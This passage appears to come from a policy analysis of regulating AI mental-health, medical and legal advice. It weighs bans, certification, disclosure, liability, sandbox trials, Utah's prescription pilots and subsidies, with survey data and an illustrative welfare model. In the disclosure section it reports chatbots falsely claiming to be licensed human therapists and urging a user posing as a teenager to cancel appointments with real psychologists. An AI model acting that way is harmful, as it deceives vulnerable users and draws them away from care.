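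In the West Health-Gallup survey, 84 percent of recent users still saw a provider, while 14 percent skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, put this at 14 million adults. That looks too high, because by the survey's own estimate 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14 percent of that is about 9 million. Nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

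*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 27.7 percent of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which implies a rate of about 17 percent for everyone else. But only 21 percent of the sample had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, so about 70 percent of the chatbot users had not. Some of them may have seen a counsellor instead. Almost two-thirds of the chatbot users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for advice.

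Ueda and colleagues came closest to measuring displacement. Among 511 people who used AI for mental health and had ever seen a professional, they compared how often people saw one before and after they started using AI.

| | Go less often | About the same | Go more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Currently seeing a professional | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 35% | 57% | 9% |
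| Household income under $40,000 | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| Household income of $125,000 or more | 22% | 59% | 18% |

If AI caused these changes, a ban would send some people back to a therapist, while others would lose the encouragement that had led them to go more often. The survey cannot show that AI was the cause, since many people in the third row may have stopped therapy because they lost their insurance or felt better, and only then turned to AI. The similar figures for rich and poor are a little surprising, since richer people can more easily afford to keep seeing a therapist while using AI.

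### People who go without help

Cost looks far more important in surveys of people who wanted treatment and did not get it than in polls of AI users, which include people who looked up minor symptoms such as a rash. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction services, estimates from a survey of more than 60,000 people that 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in 2025. Of these, 51 percent received treatment and about 27 million did not. Among people who felt they needed treatment but went without, 61 percent thought it would cost too much and 45 percent did not know how or where to get it. The most common reason, at 73 percent, was the belief that they should have coped on their own. Cheaper therapy would not by itself change that belief, but a private conversation with an app might seem easier to someone who holds it.

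Going without is even more common in law. *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, drew on a survey of about 5,000 adults. Its chapter *Seeking Legal Help* found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil problems that substantially affected them. Nearly half of those who had not sought help for a problem mentioned cost as a reason.

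A newer survey of more than 6,000 Californians suggests that people with higher incomes have much the same difficulty. According to the State Bar of California's *2024 justice gap study shows growing unmet legal needs*, people got too little help or none for 85 percent of their civil legal problems, and the pattern held at every income level. Lawyers said that one in five of the problems people brought to them were valid cases but not financially worthwhile to pursue. Legal help therefore has no close counterpart to health insurance, and a rule against AI legal advice could affect a much larger share of users the way a therapy ban affects the uninsured. The State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, calls for exploring "responsible licensure reform".

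Chatbots do not necessarily reach the people whose needs are unmet. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in Britain in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 16 percent of the 1,428 who had had a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6 percent of these users relied on AI alone. On average, the chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and they were younger and more likely to have a job.

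However, 34 percent of the chatbot users had consulted a solicitor, compared with 45 percent of the others. Some people may have used a chatbot instead of a solicitor, or people may take smaller disputes, such as one over a refund for faulty goods, to a chatbot.

### Adding up where users go

The effect of a ban on current users can be written as a sum:

Change per current user = h × S(human) + c × S(compliant AI) + m × S(uncovered chatbot) − S(banned service)

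Here h is the share of users who move to a human professional, c the share who move to an AI service that meets the law, and m the share who move to a chatbot that the law does not cover. The rest get nothing, which counts as zero. S is the user's surplus from each service after subtracting the price and expected harm. As with the children who left regulated day care, the result depends on both the service people leave and the alternative they move to, if any.

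The numbers in this example are invented. A banned app gives each user a benefit of 100 after its price, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 5,000. The expected harm is 50, so S is 50. A general-purpose chatbot carries the same risk and gives a benefit of 90, so its S is 40. The law requires a human, as in Illinois, so no AI service complies and c is zero.

| Where users go after the ban | Insured users | Uninsured users |
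|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | 50%, with a surplus of 200 | 5%, with a surplus of 20 |
| Uncovered chatbot | 30%, with a surplus of 40 | 60%, with a surplus of 40 |
| Nothing | 20% | 35% |

The therapist is worth less to uninsured users only because they pay the full fee. Insured users gain 62 each (0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 40 − 50), while uninsured users lose 25 each (0.05 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 − 50 = −25).

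If the app is more dangerous and harms 3 percent of its users, its S falls to −50, so losing it benefits them. If the chatbot is equally dangerous, its S falls to −60, and people who switch to it end up slightly worse off than if they had kept the app.

| Chance of harm | Change per insured user | Change per uninsured user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% from both the app and the chatbot | +62 | −25 |
| 3% from the app, 1% from the chatbot | +162 | +75 |
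| 3% from both | +132 | +15 |

The 15 in the last row is an average of very different outcomes. An uninsured user who stops using AI gains 50, and one who finds a therapist gains 70. One who switches to the chatbot loses 10, because it is as dangerous as the app and slightly less useful. Sixty percent of the uninsured switch to the chatbot, so most of them are worse off even though the group gains on average.

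At the lower risk, the 35 percent of the uninsured who give up on help lose 50 each and account for 70 percent of the group's total loss. The woman in Chicago, who found another chatbot, would lose only 10. A survey taken after a ban would miss the larger losses of those who gave up if it covered only people who still use AI.

With these numbers, uninsured users break even from a ban on the app when it harms 1.5 percent of its users and the chatbot harms 1 percent. If both are equally dangerous, the threshold rises to 2.25 percent. Banning an app that harmed 2 percent of its users would therefore help this group if the chatbot harmed 1 percent, but not if the chatbot also harmed 2 percent. Audits that tested both kinds of product in the same way would help to show which case applies.

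Based on KFF's figures, roughly a quarter of the people who use AI for mental health may be uninsured, though rounding makes this very uncertain. In a group of 100 users with that mix, and a 1 percent risk from both services, the 75 insured users would gain 4,650 and the 25 uninsured users would lose 625, a net gain of 4,025 that would make the ban look like a clear success.

### Why insured users had not already left

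The large gain for insured users needs an explanation, because before the ban they were using an app worth 50 to them when they could have had a therapist worth 200. Revealed preference implies that people who knew both values would already have switched, so insured users gain only if they had misjudged one of the services or if something other than price kept them from the therapist.

There is some evidence on whether users misjudge the quality of AI advice. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92 percent of young users found a chatbot's advice helpful, though the researchers warn that this could reflect flattery more than quality. Only a quarter, however, called it "very" helpful. The wider public is sceptical. In Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 36 percent of adults thought that chatbots did more to hurt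 than to help people who used them for depression, 17 percent thought the opposite, and 33 percent were not sure. Adults under 30, who use AI for mental health the most, also leaned towards harm, by 41 to 23 percent. Users may still overrate their own chatbot while worrying about other people's.

The ban can help people overcome some barriers other than price, but not all of them. Someone who has put off calling a therapist for months may be glad that the ban finally made her call, and this is a real gain. Therapy is worth less to a person who fears a forced stay in hospital, and the ban does nothing to reduce that fear. If such fears lowered the value of a therapist from 200 to 40 for every insured user, and half of them still went, the group would lose an average of 18 per person at the lower risk instead of gaining 62.

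The assumption that half of insured users would find a therapist may also be too generous. With the other numbers unchanged, insured users lose on average from a ban if fewer than 19 percent of them find one. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI. If that share of insured users moved to a therapist after a ban, the group would lose an average of 10 each. But the survey covered all kinds of health advice, and skipping one visit is different from choosing an app over a course of therapy.

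Many insured users cannot switch to a therapist because they already have one. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, 27 percent of those who used AI for mental health were also seeing a professional. For these users, the gain in the formula should include only the extra human care they get after the ban, which may be none.

A rule that some AI service could meet would change the result for people without insurance. Suppose that half of them moved to a compliant app with a surplus of 80, 30 percent moved to the uncovered chatbot, 5 percent moved to a therapist, and the rest got nothing. At the lower risk, they would gain an average of 3, whereas they would lose 25 if the law required a human.

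## Other instruments compared: certification, disclosure, liability and supervised trials

In the last example, a law that an AI service could meet gave uninsured users a small average gain, while a law that required a human left them worse off. Governments have other ways to deal with bad advice while leaving AI services on sale, and each burdens different people.

### Certification

Certification would let the woman in Chicago keep using Ash, but the mark would help her only if it was a good guide to quality and she understood what it meant. Slingshot would pay for the test only if it expected the mark to bring in enough business.

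DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model a market in which sellers choose the test. A seller does not know the quality of its own product, picks a test in private, and publishes the result only if it helps. Buyers who see no result cannot tell whether the product failed or was never tested. The seller wants a pass for any product better than buyers assume one without a published result to be, so it tends to choose a pass-or-fail test with the pass level set at exactly that assumed quality. DeMarzo and colleagues find that this level is too low.

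Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and half of all products never get a usable test result. Sellers then prefer a pass level of 0.41. Marked products have an average quality of 0.71 and unmarked ones 0.41, so an app that barely passes looks much better than it is. If a regulator raises the pass level to 0.62, the average rises to 0.81 for marked products and hardly changes for unmarked ones (0.43). Buyers learn more from the mark, and every product stays on sale. Where tests are expensive, a higher pass level also saves money because fewer sellers take them.

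Unlike these buyers, real ones may not draw the right conclusions from a mark. On the home-improvement platform described earlier, customers paid more attention to reviews than to verified licences. Research on restaurants also gives reason for doubt. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and traced the apparent benefit to an earlier salmonella outbreak.

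A user could also assume that a certification mark covers more than it does. An app certified for treating mild anxiety might be dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts, so much of the harm from a vague mark could fall on people at high risk.

In a comment to the FDA, Stanford HAI (2025) warned that no existing benchmark was complex enough to certify a model as a therapist. Researchers usually test the version of a model made for software developers, but the public uses a version with memory and adjustable personalities. Stanford HAI recommends that companies give testers access to the public version and that the government name an independent evaluator. A federal institute already fills that role for facial recognition software.

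### Disclosure

Telling people they are dealing with an AI can change how they respond. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment on a financial company's sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots sold as much as skilled workers when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, but disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80 percent. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt less heard by a supportive message when they learned an AI had written it. In the Stockholm trial of feedback on therapy exercises, however, people's beliefs about who had written the feedback made no measurable difference to their anxiety.

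Luo's customers were deciding whether to buy something during one call, so the result is a poor guide to how someone who has chosen to use a chatbot for months would respond. People who open ChatGPT already know that it is software, so a reminder gives them no new information. Disclosure is more useful against deception. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Therapy bots* describes a Boston psychiatrist who posed as a troubled teenager. Chatbots insisted that they were licensed human therapists and encouraged him to cancel appointments with real psychologists.

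A disclosure rule costs companies little and takes no service away from anyone, though Yin's result suggests it may make the service slightly less comforting. Disclosure also does not improve bad advice.

People who distrust labels therefore argue for a strict standard. Stanford HAI says that makers of mental health chatbots sometimes avoid regulation by calling them "wellness" products or adding a disclaimer. A human therapist in Canada cannot escape professional rules this way, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that no equivalent rules govern therapy chatbots there. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) adds that a company that makes its companion chatbot less addictive loses users to competitors. If so, firms that forgo a voluntary mark for safer design might gain users from those that earn it.

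These are good reasons to set a minimum standard for how the software behaves. They are weaker reasons to require a human, since a rule against misleading labels and a safety test would address the same problems. Stanford HAI assumes that people will keep using chatbots for mental health regardless of the law. It proposes requiring companies to designate a separate therapy version of a general-purpose chatbot, with stricter safeguards.

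### Liability

Suppose courts award $10 million for each death under a liability rule. The maker of a chatbot that causes one death a year per million users would then pay $10 per user each year in damages, so it would have a reason to make the chatbot safer if doing so cost less than the damages it avoided.

A free chatbot that earns $5 a year from each user cannot cover $10 per user in damages, so its maker must improve it, start charging or close it. If the maker charges or closes it, people who value it at $100 a year but cannot pay would lose it, much as they would under a ban. Courts also do not credit companies for deaths their products prevent. A chatbot that caused one death per million users and prevented two would save lives overall, but its maker would still owe $10 per user.

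As lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine grew in the 1980s, manufacturers left the American market and the price rose steeply. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI advice could keep free services available, but it would give companies less reason to be careful unless each company's tax depended on its safety record.

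Proving that a chatbot caused an injury is difficult when the user's mental illness began before the first conversation. The effects of liability also depend on what triggers it. Under a negligence rule, a company can protect itself by taking care. Under the broader reading of New York's S7263, a company's safest course would be to refuse questions that call for professional advice, and people with no professional to ask would lose most.

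### Testing before release

Two versions of the economics paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) differ on how to combine testing with other rules. In the model, a company chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and more novel algorithms carry more uncertain risks to other people. Requiring approval before release is not enough, because the company still builds algorithms that are too risky. Liability alone would work if companies could always pay for the damage, but a start-up with $1 million in assets cannot pay a $10 million award, so liability doesn't deter it enough. When testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome.

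Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, start with an algorithm that already exists and a company that is more optimistic about its risks than society is. If the company believes its chatbot is ten times safer than it is, it expects to pay $1 per user in damages instead of $10 and releases the chatbot too readily. The best policy in this version has two stages. A regulator first allows full release or limits the product to a sandbox, a trial release to a set number of users under observation. It then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. The policy works even if the company could not pay for the damage or users ignore the risk to themselves.

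The two conclusions differ largely because they rest on different assumptions. Requiring a regulator's approval can stop a company from releasing a dangerous algorithm it has already built, but it does not make the company build a safer one.

The 2025 model also gives the best size for the trial. If the chance of a clear answer rises with the square root of the number of testers, and the short and long run matter equally, that size is

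m = (ΛN)² / 4κ

where N is the number of potential users and κ is the number of testers that would guarantee an answer. Λ is the average benefit per potential user of an informed decision later, divided by the expected loss to each tester now. With a million potential users, a κ of 10,000, a later benefit of $1 each and a loss of $100 per tester, the regulator should admit 2,500 testers, who have a 50 percent chance of producing an answer. If the loss per tester doubles and the later benefit stays the same, the best number falls to 625.

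Everyone in the model is alike, and the company charges people the full amount they expect its product to be worth, so the model cannot show how a sandbox affects rich and poor users. In practice, people with no other help may be the most eager to join a trial. They would get the service first but also bear the risk of early mistakes. A trial of 2,500 people would be far too small to reveal a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

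### Utah's pilots

In January 2026 Utah began a supervised release of AI that renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah promised the developer, Doctronic, that it would not be prosecuted for unprofessional conduct as long as it kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and the AI may not prescribe new or addictive drugs. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

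Doctors' supervision decreases in stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore says the first stage covers 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about a tenth of the rest.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor, TechTarget reports. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so they disagreed in 6 to 7 percent of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has begun an independent review. That review would be more useful if it also measured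 how often two doctors disagree about the same renewal.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It recorded no robust evidence of benefits either, because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. The early results therefore provide some evidence about safety under a doctor's supervision but almost none about access to care.

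In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state, complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and recommended immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

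A renewal service can help only people who already have a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should also need access to a patient's health record from an in-person provider. The record could reveal a dangerous combination of drugs, but requiring it could shut out people who no longer have a regular doctor.

Utah's later pilots go further. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes a $19-a-month service for renewing some psychiatric drugs. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, with three stages of review by doctors. This could help someone who has no doctor. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management,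 women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three pilots approved that month could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state is also bringing in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

The same method would cost more for therapy. A doctor can check a renewal quickly, but a supervisor might have to read months of conversation to see whether a therapy app was making someone worse.

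### Federal approval

The FDA asked outside advisers about generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these products by the use their makers intend, such as diagnosing or treating a psychiatric condition. According to the FDA, an official distinguished three groups: software that is not a medical device, low-risk functions for which the agency chooses not to enforce its rules, and devices that need review before sale. The agency's background paper for the meeting proposed no change in policy.

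As of December 2025, the FDA had approved no generative AI tool for mental health (Venable 2025). Mondaq's *FDA seeks guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI considerations* reports that most of the few authorized digital mental health devices use no AI and need a prescription. The exemptions for federally authorized tools in the newer state bans are therefore less useful, because no generative therapy app qualified at that date and a prescription-only tool is little help to a person who cannot reach a prescriber.

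Companies that seek authorization face a substantial cost. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects that makers of new diagnostic tools may have to test them on patients before sale and monitor them afterwards. In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products and clinical decision support software, which Foley & Lardner's *Digital health policy* describes as a relaxation. Companies therefore have a strong reason to call their apps wellness products. This keeps cheap apps on sale but penalizes firms willing to claim, and prove, that their app treats an illness.

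### Crisis duties, minors and recalls

Some rules target the conversations or users where harm is most likely. Bernstein surveys laws and bills that would make companies flag or freeze conversations about suicide, offer sources of help, or alert a parent or the authorities. Others forbid features that foster emotional dependence. Adults who have no professional to consult can still use the service under such rules. But alerts could deter people who confide in a chatbot because they fear the consequences of telling a person.

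Other bills bar minors from chatbots that simulate human relationships. They could protect teenagers from manipulation, but a teenager who has told nobody else about a problem would lose an outlet, and adults might have to prove their age.

Bernstein proposes that a regulator approve new companion chatbots before launch and have the power to recall those already on sale. In other industries, companies start most recalls themselves because they know a regulator could force one. Chatbot companies would have to report harmful effects and changes in use so that the regulator could spot problems early. They could often fix a fault with a remote update, so users would keep the service. To reach foreign companies, the government could order Apple and Google to remove an app from their American stores.

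The brief excludes therapy uses, though its reasoning can extend to them. Bernstein argues that bans on unsafe companions are recalls, since a company can redesign the product and bring it back. The Illinois law is not a recall by that definition, because no redesign could bring Ash back. Bernstein also notes that more than a third of applications for new drugs first receive a letter listing their faults, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. A small app maker might run out of money before winning approval.

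A recall power gives people without a professional earlier access to a service than approval does, but the first users bear any harm until enough reports arrive to prompt a recall.

### Paying for services that comply

Public money can help people who lose a cheap app, if there is something good for them to buy. In the earlier example, uninsured users gained an average of 3 when half of them moved to a compliant app worth 80 to them after its price. Suppose that the app costs $30 and the government pays for it. It is then worth 110 to each user, and 70 percent move to it. If another 15 percent use the uncovered chatbot, 5 percent see a therapist and 10 percent go without, the average gain rises from 3 to 34:

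0.7 × 110 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 − 50 = 34

The subsidy costs $21 per former user (70 percent of $30) and raises the average gain by $31. The extra $10 comes from people who would otherwise have chosen the riskier chatbot or nothing. The other $21 is a transfer from taxpayers to users.

In Illinois, the money could pay only for therapy from a human. Eight sessions at $150 would cost $1,200 per person. As long as therapists are scarce, part of that spending would raise fees or lengthen waits for other clients.

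Germany combines a subsidy with a standard. Since 2020 its public health insurers have paid for health apps on an official list, including several for depression and anxiety. An app can join the list provisionally for a year while its maker gathers evidence that it works. Patients need a prescription or proof of a diagnosis, so they still need some contact with a professional. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for some FDA-cleared mental health devices in 2025, but only as part of a clinician's care, which does little for people who have no clinician.

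The table gives the likely effects on each group. Most of the entries are based on theory, because few governments have tried these instruments on AI advice.

| Instrument | Users with a professional | Users without one | Users at high risk | Professionals | Makers of purpose-built apps | Makers of general-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI therapy | Lose little | Lose the app | Gain or lose, depending on what they use next | May gain clients | Lose the market | May gain users |
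| Certification | Keep their choices | Keep the cheap option | May misread the mark | Face more competition | Pay for a test if it is worthwhile | Can do without the mark |
| Disclosure | Notice little change | Keep the cheap option | Gain if a chatbot was posing as human | Lose little | Pay little | Pay little |
| Liability | May pay more | May lose free services | Get compensation if they can prove injury | May gain clients if services close | May be unable to pay damages | Pay for harm across many users |
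| Sandbox, then approval | Wait for the product | Wait, or join the trial | Bear early harm if admitted | Supervise at first, then face competition | Pay for the trial | Pay only if the rule covers them |
| Crisis duties and recall | Notice little change | Keep the service unless a recall removes it | Gain most, though alerts may deter some | May receive more referrals | Pay for safeguards and reports | Pay too, if the rule covers them |
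| Standard with a subsidy | Gain little and pay some of the tax | Gain most, if they can enrol | Get a safer service | Face subsidized competition | Gain customers if they pass | Lose some users |
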